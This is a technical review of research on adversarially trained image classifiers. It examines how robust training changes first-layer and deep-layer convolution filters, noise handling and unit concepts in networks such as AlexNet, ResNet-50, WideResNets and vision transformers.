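Chen and colleagues trained the robust networks with an ℓ2 budget of 3 and seven PGD steps of size 0.5. This budget, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224×224 colour image, allows each value to change by up to about 0.008, or 2 on the 0–255 scale. They took the standard networks, already trained, from the public collection of PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. The table shows each pair as standard → robust. Accuracy under attack was measured with the same PGD settings as in training, and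 total variation is the mean over a network's convolution layers.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Mean total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.52% → 39.83% | 0.18% → 22.27% | 110.20 → 63.59 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.78% → 43.57% | 0.08% → 31.23% | 36.53 → 22.79 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% → 57.90% | 0.35% → 36.11% | 18.35 → 19.96 |

Total variation fell by 42% in AlexNet and 38% in GoogLeNet but rose by 9% in ResNet-50. Chen and colleagues conclude that robust filters are much smoother on average, but they do not discuss the exception. The exception is awkward for their conclusion because the adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust of the three networks under this attack.

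(Only the comparison within a row means anything. An 11×11 grid has 220 pairs of neighbouring weights, a 7×7 grid has 84 and a 3×3 grid has 12, so networks with larger filters tend to have larger sums whatever the filters look like.)

Chen and colleagues also plotted total variation layer by layer. For AlexNet and GoogLeNet, they report that the robust network generally has lower values in the main convolution layers. For ResNet-50, they claim this only for the first layer. If that layer became smoother while the network's mean went up, at least one later layer must have become rougher by the same measure, so robust filters are not smoother in every layer of this network.

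Each architecture had only one standard and one robust network, so we can't tell how much total variation differs between two networks trained in exactly the same way. That matters less for a fall of 42% than for a rise of 9%, which could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues also did not train the standard networks themselves, so settings that affect the size of the weights may not have matched those of the robust ones. The robust networks lost between 17 and 26 percentage points of clean accuracy, which could also account for some of the difference in total variation.

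Chen and colleagues compared individual patterns in the 64 filterbanks of AlexNet's first layer. Each filterbank has one 11×11 filter per colour, so it can be printed as a small colour picture. For each filterbank in the standard network, they used Spearman's rank correlation to find the most similar one in the robust network. This method ranks the 363 weights in each filterbank from lowest to highest and correlates the ranks, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not affect the match. In most pairs, the standard filterbank had the higher total variation.

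This makes the compared filterbanks more alike, but the matches vary in quality. One pair had a correlation of 0.93 and another only 0.36, which is too low to call the robust filterbank a smoother version of the standard one. The search also ran only from standard to robust filterbanks, so the same robust filterbank can be the nearest match for several standard ones, and robust filterbanks that resemble nothing in the standard network are left out.

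### Smoother, or only smaller?

Total variation also falls when weights merely shrink, and Chen and colleagues don't mention rescaling the weights before measuring it. The size of the weights doesn't affect the rank correlation, but it does affect the total variations they then compared. Making every weight 42% smaller would, on its own, produce the 42% fall in AlexNet.

Robust networks may indeed have smaller first-layer weights. In *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019) printed the first layers of AlexNet and ResNet-50 and observed smaller values in the robust networks. Their pairs are better matched than those of Chen and colleagues, because they trained both members from scratch, several times, with the same optimiser and the same 90-epoch schedule. They trained the robust networks with one-step FGSM attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005.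 The robust ResNet-50 lost 4.3 points of clean accuracy, compared with 18.2 in Chen and colleagues' pair. Itazuri and colleagues describe the filters from pictures and report no total variation or other statistic for the weights.

The smaller values do not make the networks less sensitive to weak edges and textures, although Itazuri and colleagues explain them that way. Their explanation would be plausible without batch normalization, but ResNet-50 uses it and they added it to AlexNet. Batch normalization subtracts from each output channel its average over a batch of images, then divides by the channel's standard deviation. If all the weights in a filterbank halve, the standard deviation also halves, so the division restores the original output almost exactly.

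The same argument weakens two of the three total-variation results. PyTorch's GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 also use batch normalization, so the overall size of a filterbank's weights has practically no effect on what these networks compute. This size depends largely on training details, such as how strongly the optimiser pulls weights towards zero. The 38% fall in GoogLeNet and the 9% rise in ResNet-50 could therefore be changes of size without a change of shape. ResNet-50's later filters could even have become smoother in shape while their weights grew.

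PyTorch's AlexNet has no batch normalization, so smaller first-layer weights produce a weaker output, at least until later layers compensate. But a weaker output doesn't imply a smoother filter, because scaling down the weights reduces the response to coarse and fine patterns by the same factor. Rescaling the filters before computing total variation, or comparing their frequency responses, would show whether the filters in all three architectures are smoother or only have smaller weights. Neither test would require new training, since the trained weights already exist.

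The pictures are a partial answer to this objection. Chen and colleagues describe the edge filters of the standard networks as noisier in all three architectures. Such noise is a feature of shape, because the weights vary irregularly from one position to the next within a single stripe, and shrinking the stripe would not make it smooth. The case for smoother first-layer filters on ImageNet rests on these pictures at least as much as on the table of numbers.

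### Fewer colours

Chen and colleagues judged the first-layer filters of the robust networks to be less diverse as well as smoother. The standard AlexNet had colourful edge detectors, while those in the robust version were often black and white. GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 showed a similar contrast.

This seems to conflict with the survey by Gavrikov and Keuper, who found more diverse and more orthogonal filters in robust models. But their survey covers only 3×3 filters, not the 11×11 and 7×7 first-layer filters that Chen and colleagues examined. The two groups also use "diverse" differently, as a small example can show.

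Let $E$ be a grid of weights that detects a vertical edge. A black-and-white edge detector applies the same grid to all three colours, so its filterbank is $(E,E,E)$. A detector for edges between red and green could be $(E,-E,0)$. The cosine between these two filterbanks is

$$\frac{1\cdot1+1\cdot(-1)+1\cdot0}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt2}=0,$$

so they are at right angles and the orthogonality measure counts them as fully distinct. If training replaces the red–green detector with another copy of $(E,E,E)$, the cosine becomes 1 and the orthogonality of the layer falls. Variance entropy can miss the change, because it pools the single-channel grids and ignores which colour each belongs to. It treats $E$ and $-E$ as one pattern at different strengths. A first layer can thus lose most of its colour detectors while its variance entropy stays much the same.

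Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023) later examined the same robust AlexNet and reached a different conclusion about the diversity of its filters. Their paper, *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, is about how well networks predict the activity of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. They compared first-layer filterbanks from three versions of AlexNet: the standard one, the robust one that Chen and colleagues had trained, and their own, whose layers they trained separately.

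They found more low-frequency filters in the robust network than in the standard one, whose filters tended towards fine stripes. This supports the claim of smoothness, but it is a second analysis of the same robust network, not a replication. They described the filters of all three networks as diverse, with many orientations and sizes. However, they printed the filters in greyscale to compare only their spatial structure, which removed the colours in which Chen and colleagues saw a loss of diversity. The two descriptions are consistent if adversarial training mainly removed colour contrasts and left a wide range of black-and-white patterns. Even in greyscale, the robust network had fewer small spots without an orientation than either of the other networks.

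The third network adds a useful control to the matched pairs because it was trained without attacks. It too had more low-frequency filters than the standard AlexNet, so such filters in a first layer are evidently not unique to adversarial training. Its training used random Gaussian noise, small image patches and a different learning objective, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give a more recent example, using a separately trained robust network. Their paper *EasyRobust*, which describes a software toolkit for training and testing robust image models, shows the 7×7 first-layer filters of a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They report that the standard filters extract edges and colours and that adversarial training has "largely suppressed" such detail. This agrees with what Chen and colleagues saw in the same architecture, but they too show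 only one pair of networks and do not measure the filters.

Mao and colleagues go on to suggest that the robust network concentrates on higher-level features such as the shapes of objects. First-layer filters cannot support that. A 7×7 window covers about a thousandth of a 224×224 image, which is too little to contain the outline of an object, and a network could combine smooth edge detectors into textures just as well as into shapes. (Chen and colleagues did find a preference for shape in their robust networks, but by testing whole networks on altered images.)

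### Noise in the first layer

If the smoothness of robust filters affects how they process images, they should let through less pixel-level noise. Chen and colleagues tested this by running images through both versions of AlexNet with and without Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to each pixel value.

The three example filters from earlier, which all leave a uniformly grey image unchanged, show why this test is informative. When the input contains noise that is independent at each pixel, a filter multiplies the noise's strength by the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This factor is 1/3 for the box blur, 1 for the single central weight and 3 for the checkerboard. The blur reduces noise because it averages nine random amounts that partly cancel, but it preserves a photograph's slow changes in brightness.

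The noise had a standard deviation of 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mildest level in ImageNet-C, a standard collection of distorted photographs. In a 224×224 colour image this has an ℓ2 length of about 31, ten times the limit for the attacks used in training. The noise does much less harm than an attack of the same length because its direction is random. The test used the 17,693 images that both networks labelled correctly without noise. For each channel, Chen and colleagues averaged the total variation of the output over these images and plotted the value with noise against the value without it.

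In the robust network, the first-layer channels lay on the diagonal of the plot, so the noise hardly changed their total variation. In the standard network, most channels lay above the diagonal, so the noise had passed through. This is better evidence than the total variation of the weights, because a smaller filterbank on its own lowers the clean and noisy values in the same proportion. It isn't conclusive, because a channel with small outputs sits near the corner of the plot, where even a large relative increase moves it only a short distance from the diagonal. Chen and colleagues plot the result without giving the ratios, which would have removed this doubt.

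The robust channels also changed less in the third and fifth layers, though the gap between the networks narrowed with depth. Chen and colleagues infer that most of the noise removal happens in the early layers. The measurements are consistent with this, but they do not show how the deeper filters would respond to noise, because little noise reaches them in the robust network. Testing this would require adding noise directly to the input of a deeper layer.

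Chen and colleagues proposed that smooth filters make robust classifiers better at recognising noisy images. Their accuracy figures support this for only one of the three architectures. The table gives accuracy on noisy versions of images that both networks in a pair labelled correctly when clean. Shot noise is a random error that grows with brightness, as in photographs taken in poor light.

| Architecture | Gaussian noise: standard → robust | Shot noise: standard → robust |
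|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 10.79% → 55.95% | 10.93% → 53.12% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.36% → 26.56% | 50.39% → 24.53% |
| ResNet-50 | 45.72% → 33.57% | 41.42% → 43.61% |

Chen and colleagues show the channel measurements only for AlexNet, which is also the only architecture whose robust version was more accurate under Gaussian noise than the standard version. In GoogLeNet, the robust first layer also looked smoother and total variation fell by nearly as much as in AlexNet, but accuracy under Gaussian noise dropped by more than half.

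One possible reason is that the robust GoogLeNet classified even clean images less confidently, so a small disturbance was enough to change its answer. Another is that the standard GoogLeNet already handled noise well in its later layers, so a smoother first layer would have helped it little. Chen and colleagues did not test either explanation. In both, the outcome depends on layers beyond the first, which is also where the total variation of ResNet-50 must have risen.

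## A survey of 71 public robust models: diversity and degeneracy by depth

In their 2022 survey, Gavrikov and Keuper compared the filters from every 3×3 layer of 71 robust networks with those of standard networks with the same architectures. They concluded that robust networks have more diverse filters, more orthogonal filterbanks and fewer near-zero filters. This is true of the sample as a whole, but the change depends on depth and dataset. In CIFAR networks, filters become more diverse in the deep layers but less diverse in the first layer. In ImageNet networks, the 3×3 filters hardly change.

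### The networks and their counterparts

Gavrikov and Keuper had already found that the robust ImageNet classifiers in their filter database had almost no near-zero filters in their deeper layers and had higher variance entropy at every depth. But they compared these classifiers with all the other ImageNet classifiers in the database, whatever their architecture, so the contrast could have come from differences in architecture. The survey removes that problem by comparing networks with the same architecture.

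The 71 robust networks came from RobustBench's ℓ∞ leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (images of the same size in 100 classes) and ImageNet, with a budget of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The networks span 13 architectures and contain 615,863,744 filters of size 3×3, an average of about 8.7 million per network. Gavrikov and Keuper also trained one standard network for each architecture, without extra data. Their ImageNet training worked badly, so for that dataset they used trained networks from timm, a public library of image models.

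| Dataset | 3×3 filters per network | Standard: clean accuracy | Robust: clean accuracy | Robust: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1 million | 92.2% | 86.9% | 56.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3 million | 72.7% | 62.2% | 29.0% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 million | 78.5% | 60.7% | 30.8% |

These are averages over networks that vary a lot in size. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of the filter count is 10.5 million, which is more than the mean. The total and the averages together imply that only about five of the 71 networks were for ImageNet, a sample the researchers call small.

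### The same patterns in different proportions

Gavrikov and Keuper discarded near-zero filters, rescaled the rest, and ran one principal component analysis on the filters of all the robust networks and another on those of all the standard networks.

The two analyses produced nearly the same nine patterns. The difference was in how much of the variance each pattern explained:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
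|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67% | 12% | 8% | 5% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Robust | 39% | 21% | 14% | 9% | 6% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

In the standard networks, a single pattern at different strengths accounts for two-thirds of the variation. In the robust networks, it takes three patterns to account for more than that. The entropy calculated from these rounded shares is about 0.52 for the standard networks and 0.75 for the robust ones. Random weights would score about 0.95, so the robust filters are more varied than the standard ones but still distinguishable from untrained filters.

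These shares reflect first layers very little, because every filter counts equally and wide layers have far more of them. In WideResNet-34-10, a common architecture in the survey's field, the first layer has 48 filters. The last ten 3×3 layers have 3.9 million of the network's 5.1 million filters, or 76%. If adversarial training made all 48 first-layer filters identical, the percentages in the table would not change.

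Pooling also mixes variety within layers with variety between them. If each layer used only one pattern, but a different one from its neighbours, the pooled filters would still look diverse. The entropy of individual layers, which Gavrikov and Keuper also measured, is therefore better evidence.

The close match between the nine patterns is less surprising given the results of *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs* (Guth and Ménard, 2024). Guth and Ménard trained versions of VGG-11, a plain network with eight convolution layers, and computed the principal patterns of the filters in each layer. The first layer had its own patterns, but all later layers shared the same set, whether the filters were 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 and whether the network was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. The set was only slightly distorted when they gave the ImageNet pictures random labels. The later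 layers differed mainly in how much variance each pattern explained.

If neither the dataset nor the labels affect the patterns much, there is little reason to expect adversarial training to replace them. Guth and Ménard also built a network whose spatial filters were fixed copies of these patterns and trained only the weights that mix channels. It recovered most of the original performance. They did not study robust networks, but their result suggests that any change in the survey would appear in the shares of the patterns, and that the patterns themselves are not informative.

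### Divergence by dataset and depth

Gavrikov and Keuper compared the filter shapes of robust and standard networks using the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.55 for CIFAR-10, 0.16 for CIFAR-100 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

The database offers a rough scale for these numbers. Gavrikov and Keuper trained ten copies of the small network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, and the copies diverged by less than 0.00053. For MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, the divergence between copies reached nearly 0.026. The CIFAR-10 figure is about twenty times even the larger value, so chance cannot explain it. The ImageNet figure is within the range that reseeding alone can produce in some architectures. (The scale is rough because the database comparison kept near-zero filters and matched single networks, not groups.)

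Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 was the exception in which mean total variation rose. A shift from blurs to more structured filters in deep layers would raise total variation, but the survey found hardly any such shift in 3×3 filters for ImageNet. The rise is therefore more likely to come from larger weights or chance than from rougher shapes, though Chen and colleagues trained against ℓ2 attacks and the survey covers only ℓ∞ models.

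The divergence peaks at two depths. Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network into ten equal parts by depth and treated the first convolution layer separately. Divergence was much higher in the first layer than in the layers just after it, stayed low through most of the network, and rose again towards the end. The second peak was in the last 20% of the depth for both CIFAR datasets and in the eighth of the ten parts for ImageNet, which had almost no divergence after that.

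Adding second-layer filters to those of the first layer made the early peak vanish. In a WideResNet-34-10, the first layer has 48 filters and the second has 2,560, so second-layer filters make up 98% of the combined group. The test therefore shows that the second layer hardly differs between standard and robust networks, and that the early change is confined to the first layer.

The height of the early peak is less certain than its existence. For the database, Gavrikov and Keuper computed the divergence from histograms with 70 bins. A first layer has so few filters that many bins would be nearly empty, which inflates this kind of divergence. If the survey used the same histograms, its value for the first layer is probably too high relative to those for the deep layers, which contain millions of filters. Pictures of the filters confirm that the first layer did change.

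### First layers: sums of colours at one pixel

Gavrikov and Keuper displayed all the first-layer filters of a robust WideResNet-34-10 for CIFAR-10, trained by Addepalli and colleagues, next to those of the standard version. The standard network had the expected variety of filters. In the robust network, many filterbanks only computed a weighted sum of one pixel's red, green and blue values, without using the neighbouring pixels. Almost all the robust networks in the survey had many such filters.

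These filters in effect have a single central weight, so they do not smooth anything. Mądry and colleagues had described the first layer of their MNIST network as degrading into a few thresholding filters. Gavrikov and Keuper use the same name for the new filters and say they can play much the same role, cutting off small perturbations when followed by a ReLU.

The direct evidence for this role on photographs is thin. The researchers passed a photograph of a cat and an attacked copy through some randomly chosen thresholding filterbanks of the same robust network and plotted the difference in output. In some filterbanks the perturbation disappeared from the cat, in others from the background or foreground. This shows that the filters can remove perturbations from parts of an image, but not how much they contribute to robust accuracy, because the researchers did not remove or replace them.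 An earlier experiment by Schmidt and colleagues gives some reason for doubt, since fixed thresholds in the first layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. However, those thresholds were the same for every image region and colour, whereas a trained network can learn its colour weights and cut-offs together with its later layers.

The finding also seems to conflict with that of Wang and colleagues, who saw smoother first-layer filters in a robust CIFAR-10 network. They judged smoothness by whether neighbouring weights had matching colours, and a filter whose only large weight is at the centre scores fairly well on that test. Only four of the twelve pairs of neighbours in a 3×3 grid include the centre, so in the other eight both weights are near zero and have the same colour. Some of the filters that looked smooth could therefore have been thresholding filters, which don't block fine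 detail. Telling smooth filters from thresholding filters would require the frequency responses of Wang and colleagues' filters.

### Deep layers: fewer blurs and fewer idle filters

The contrast is reversed in the last convolution layer. Gavrikov and Keuper printed a random sample of that layer's filters from the same two WideResNets. Most of the standard filters resembled Gaussian blurs, with weights that fade from the centre outwards, while the robust filters had more varied structure. This change was visible over several layers, unlike the one at the input.

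Variance entropy, which is low when most filters in a layer are blurs, fits that picture. It stayed fairly constant through the early and middle layers of the CIFAR networks and fell in the deep ones. In the robust networks the fall began later and was smaller. (For this measure the researchers did not rescale the filters, so large filters influence it more than small ones.)

Blurs in the last layer may arise because a WideResNet averages each final channel over the whole grid before it classifies the image. If nothing non-linear came between the last filters and this average, only the sum of a filter's nine weights would matter, apart from effects at the border. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, would then push each filter towards a uniform blur, because nine equal weights give the smallest sum of squares for a given total. A ReLU does come in between, so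 the argument is only approximate, and nobody has tested it on these networks. It would explain why an ordinary network has little structure in its last filters, but not why a robust network keeps more.

At every depth, near-zero filters were common in some standard CIFAR networks and rare in others. Robust networks had fewer of them and varied less. Gavrikov and Keuper name two exceptions to these low values, the first layers and the deepest layers of CIFAR-10 networks. An exception in the first layer would be unsurprising given the results from the robust MNIST networks.

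Orthogonality rose with depth almost without interruption in the robust networks until the last tenth of their depth, whereas in the standard networks it rose and then began to fall. Part of the rise occurs because deeper layers are wider. The fall is more informative because it goes against this effect. The filterbanks in the deep layers of standard networks must overlap more than their width would predict, so some channels largely repeat others.

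All these differences were smaller on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, and smallest on ImageNet. Both the adversarially trained and the normally trained ImageNet networks had high entropy at all depths and few degenerate filters, so adversarial training had little to improve.

The step from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 is odder, in that the entropy gap between standard and robust networks narrowed because the robust networks became less diverse in their deep layers. The entropy of the standard networks showed no clear difference between the two datasets, though one might expect them to learn more varied filters to distinguish 100 classes. This fits poorly with the researchers' explanation that harder tasks leave less of a network unused. It also differs from the results in Gavrikov and Keuper's database, where identical standard networks trained on both datasets showed more degeneration on CIFAR-10.

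### Why filters can be more diverse overall and less diverse at the input

Chen and colleagues saw a loss of diversity in ImageNet first layers. This does not contradict the survey, because Gavrikov and Keuper left those layers out. They did include first layers on CIFAR, where they also describe a varied set of filters being replaced by many of one kind.

Ordinary training produces much more varied filters in the first layer than in the deepest layers. Across all first layers in the database, most of them from standard networks, the first principal component explained only 26% of the variance. The nine variance shares that Gavrikov and Keuper report for these layers give an entropy of about 0.90, compared with an average of about 0.5 in the last tenth of the depth. This leaves much room for adversarial training to reduce variety in the first layer and increase it in the deep layers. It does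 both on CIFAR, but any average over filters reflects almost only the increase.

Averaging over layers would give the first layer more weight, but still only about 1/30 of the total in a WideResNet-34-10. Either way, a single figure for "filter diversity" in practice describes the deep layers.

First layers also lose different kinds of diversity. AlexNet's large ImageNet filters lost their colours but kept many orientations. In the small filters for CIFAR, many filterbanks lose their spatial structure and differ from one another in how they weight the colours. The printed filters of robust AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 show smoother edge detectors, with none dominated by a single weight, although Gavrikov and Keuper expected the first layers of ImageNet networks to change as those of CIFAR networks had. The datasets, budgets and filter sizes all differ, so it isn't clear which is responsible.

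### Other differences between the standard and robust networks

The two groups differed in more than adversarial training. Some of the robust networks had trained on extra images, collected or generated, and the standard CIFAR networks had not. Gavrikov and Keuper name a lack of training samples as one cause of degenerate filters, so more data can reduce degeneration by itself. The survey has no standard network trained on the same extra images, which would be a fair control. The standard ImageNet networks came from a library, with training recipes that other people had tuned for clean accuracy.

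Weight decay is another possible cause. It shrinks filters that contribute little to the network's output until they count as near zero. The survey does not list the settings for its standard networks. For the CIFAR networks in the database, Gavrikov and Keuper set the weight decay to 0.01, at least twenty times the values common in adversarial training on CIFAR (about 0.0002 to 0.0005). If they used the same setting again, it could account for many of the near-zero filters in the standard networks, and perhaps for some of the uniform blurs.

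The networks were also very large for CIFAR. In the database, ResNet-9 reached 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-152 only 93.5%, so the additional layers did not improve accuracy. Networks like these had more near-zero filters in deeper layers, and entropy was close to 0 in some of their late layers. The survey's CIFAR networks have over four times as many 3×3 filters as its ImageNet networks, for a much easier task. The large difference on CIFAR may therefore reflect unused capacity in the standard networks as much as the effect of adversarial training. Gavrikov and Keuper raise this possibility and leave open whether the harder dataset or the smaller networks made the ImageNet pairs so similar. They add that the robust ImageNet networks were less robust than the CIFAR ones, and that their smaller attack budget may obscure their true robustness.

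One could test this by excluding degenerate layers and checking whether the divergence remains. Gavrikov and Keuper did so for the database, but not for the comparison of robust and standard networks. They excluded layers whose entropy was close to that of random weights, and layers with both an entropy under 0.5 and at least 14% near-zero filters. Although they attribute most of the divergence between networks to degeneration, they found no clear relation between the share of degenerate layers in a group and its divergence from other groups. They suspected that their thresholds were the cause. In the survey they removed near-zero filters individually, which eliminates idle filters but keeps layers in which every filter is a blur.

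The 71 networks are also not independent. They come from 30 papers, and several papers contributed networks with the same architecture, similar methods or the same additional data. One paper's method prunes robust networks, which deliberately sets weights to zero. All the robust networks with a given architecture are compared with a single standard network, so a quirk in that network's training affects every one of those comparisons. The number of separate comparisons is therefore closer to 13, the number of architectures, than to 71. This matters less for CIFAR-10, where the difference is large and visible in the published results, than for ImageNet, where about five networks are too few to support firm conclusions about small effects.

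The restriction to 3×3 filters also matters most for ImageNet models. A ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million such filters, whose 11.3 million weights make up less than half of the network. Most of the other weights are in 1×1 filters, which mix channels and have no spatial shape. If adversarial training changes how a network combines channels, the survey's measures of filter shape cannot detect it, and orthogonality would detect it only within the 3×3 layers.

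### ConvNeXt and vision transformers

Newer architectures would allow a cleaner comparison. In an ordinary convolution layer, each output channel is a sum over hundreds of filters, so it is hard to infer what the sum does from the shape of a single filter. A depthwise layer applies one filter to each channel, and a separate 1×1 layer mixes the channels. ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional design with features taken from transformers, does most of its spatial filtering in 7×7 depthwise layers. It has far fewer spatial filters, but each matters more and is large enough to show a clear pattern.

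Researchers already know a good deal about these filters in standard networks. Babaiee and colleagues clustered millions of depthwise filters and found the same few types across depths, architectures and datasets. They then searched a trained ConvNeXt V2 Tiny for the smallest set that would serve and arrived at eight "master key filters". Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari (2025), in *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters*, described the eight mathematically:

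- four compute a difference between neighbouring pixels, slightly off centre and at a very fine scale;
- two compute a horizontal or vertical difference after moderate smoothing;
- one sharpens the image;
- one is a Gaussian blur.

When Lindeberg and colleagues replaced the learned filters with idealised versions of these eight, the network was almost as accurate on ImageNet as with filters trained from scratch. Like Guth and Ménard's patterns, the eight filters could serve as fixed categories for describing a robust network. Counting how often each type occurs at each depth would show directly whether adversarial training favours blurs, as the work on first layers suggests, or replaces them with structured filters, as in the deep layers of CIFAR networks. The counts would also distinguish kinds of change that total variation and entropy each reduce to one number.

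*On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) covers adversarial training on ImageNet for a series of designs between ResNet and ConvNeXt, and these networks would suit a filter comparison. Each robust network started from the weights of a standard one with the same architecture, so the filters before and after adversarial training would be unusually closely matched. They might also be more alike than filters from two separate runs. The paper includes pictures of adversarial perturbations, but there appears to be no published comparison of the filters in these or other robust ConvNeXts.

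For vision transformers there is at least a comparison by eye. A transformer of the type ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches of 16×16 pixels and passes each through 768 filterbanks of the same size. This patch embedding amounts to a convolution that moves 16 pixels at a time, and it is the counterpart of a first layer. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained such networks on ImageNet with a mixture of losses,

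$$\alpha\,L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adversarial}},$$

so that $\alpha=1$ is standard training and $\alpha=0$ is adversarial training, here with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The standard network had 82.64% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The robust one had 76.88% and, under a 40-step PGD attack, 56.19%.

The patch filters of the two networks looked different. Among the mixtures, the filters at $\alpha=0.2$ resembled those of pure adversarial training, and those at $\alpha=0.8$ resembled those of standard training. At 0.4 and 0.6 they resembled neither, nor a blend of the two. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that training on both kinds of images leads to a new, hybrid representation. This is a third type of architecture in which adversarial training changes the input filters, but they report no statistics for the filters, so it is unclear whether these become smoother, simpler or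 more diverse.

Another experiment by Rebuffi and colleagues shows more clearly that the input filters alone do not determine robustness. They trained a vision transformer with two classification tokens, one for clean and one for attacked images. A classification token is a learned vector, here of 768 numbers, that the network processes alongside the image patches. The two modes shared all 86 million other weights, including the patch filters at the input. With the clean token, the network had 83.56% clean accuracy and 0.01% robust accuracy. With the other token, its robust accuracy was 49.87%, nearly as high as after full adversarial training.

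## Tests with chosen images: the features that standard and robust networks use

The vision transformer of Rebuffi and colleagues resisted attacks with one token but not with another, although it used the same patch filters with both. Weights alone therefore do not show which image features a network uses. Researchers test trained networks on images designed to reveal these features, such as stripes of a known width, a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, or photographs without their fine detail.

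### Striped patches

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, used a method from neuroscience in which researchers show an animal striped Gabor patches and note which stripe width makes a cell in its visual cortex respond most. Kong and colleagues showed such patches to standard and robust versions of two ImageNet networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18. The patches came in ten orientations, ten spatial frequencies and ten phases (positions of the stripes within the patch). A unit (one output channel of a layer) "prefers" the frequency that makes it respond most.

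In each network, the researchers tested the layer whose responses best predicted recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, in macaque monkeys. Fewer units in the robust networks preferred high frequencies, and more preferred middle ones of about 19 cycles per image. To compare these preferences with those of macaque cells, the researchers used a similarity score based on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

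| Architecture | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.763 ± 0.033 | 0.817 ± 0.032 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.771 ± 0.039 | 0.790 ± 0.036 |

The ranges are standard deviations over 1,000 repetitions. The ResNet-50 score rose by about one and a half standard deviations and the ResNet-18 score by only half of one, so the ResNet-18 result is weak on its own. The robust ResNet-18 was also trained with a small ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual one for ImageNet. Across 40 networks, 14 of them robust, the similarity score correlated moderately with accuracy under attack (R = 0.544).

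Adversarial training did not remove the preference for fine detail. In all four networks, many units responded most strongly to the highest frequency tested, 56 cycles per image, but few macaque cells do. Some of these units would probably respond even more strongly to finer patterns, since an image 224 pixels wide can hold stripes twice as fine.

### Fewer dimensions in the responses, more variety in the filters

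Kong and colleagues also ran the networks on 2,816 photographs and applied principal component analysis to the responses of each layer. The resulting variances, listed from largest to smallest, form the eigenspectrum. They fall off roughly as a power of their rank $n$:

$$\lambda_n\propto n^{-\alpha}.$$

From the 10th component to the 100th, the variance falls tenfold if $\alpha=1$ but only about threefold if $\alpha=0.5$. With a larger exponent, the first few components account for more of the variance, so the responses are effectively lower-dimensional.

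Late components tend to encode fine features of the image. According to a theory that Stringer and colleagues developed for the visual cortex of mice, if the exponent $\alpha$ is below 1, these components hold so much variance that a tiny change in the image can change the responses without limit. Recordings from mice and macaques give exponents of about 1. In both architectures, the robust network had a higher exponent than the standard one across its layers, but the values stayed far below 1.

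The exponent is not very useful for comparing networks of different designs. Across the 40 networks, it correlated only weakly with accuracy under attack (R = 0.362), and the correlation did not hold up when the researchers changed the regression method used to pick the V1-like layer. But when a standard and a robust network shared the same architecture, the robust one usually had the higher exponent.

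Kong and colleagues found lower-dimensional responses in robust networks, whereas Gavrikov and Keuper found more varied filters. The findings differ partly because they concern different networks. The filters became more varied in the deep layers of CIFAR models but hardly changed in ImageNet models, the kind that Kong and colleagues studied. Both findings could also hold for a single layer, because variance entropy depends only on the weights, while the eigenspectrum also depends on the images.

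Suppose an image contains two independent quantities, a coarse one with variance 100 and a fine one with variance 1. Suppose also that two layers each have four linear filters, one positive and one negative for each quantity.

| Layer | Weights on coarse / fine | Share of weight variance: coarse / fine | Share of response variance: coarse / fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ±1 / ±10 | 1% / 99% | 50% / 50% |
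| B | ±1 / ±1 | 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% |

Layer B has more varied weights than layer A and lower-dimensional responses. Layer A amplifies the faint quantity tenfold, which gives it equal importance in the output but also amplifies any small perturbation of it tenfold. Photographs resemble this example because most of their variance lies in coarse patterns. Nobody has yet measured both weight variety and response dimensionality in the same layers of a robust network.

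### Unit labels, shape and texture

Stripes show which frequencies excite a unit. To find which things in a photograph excite it, Chen and colleagues used Network Dissection, which compares the region where a unit responds with regions that people have outlined and named. The match is the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Each unit gets the label that fits it best out of about 1,400 concepts in six categories: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours.

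The robust GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the standard one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer part detectors. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. The increases were often larger in later layers. The remaining object detectors in AlexNet also shifted to simpler things, with 30 fewer units for dogs and 40 more for sky in the robust network. Each unit in the robust AlexNet responded to 22.4 concepts on average, compared with 26.1 in the standard one.

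The robust networks gained colour detectors even though they had lost many of the colourful edge filters in their first layer. Both changes can occur together because a unit that responds to any large blue area counts as a colour detector, and a network can gain such units in its later layers while losing filters for the border between red and green.

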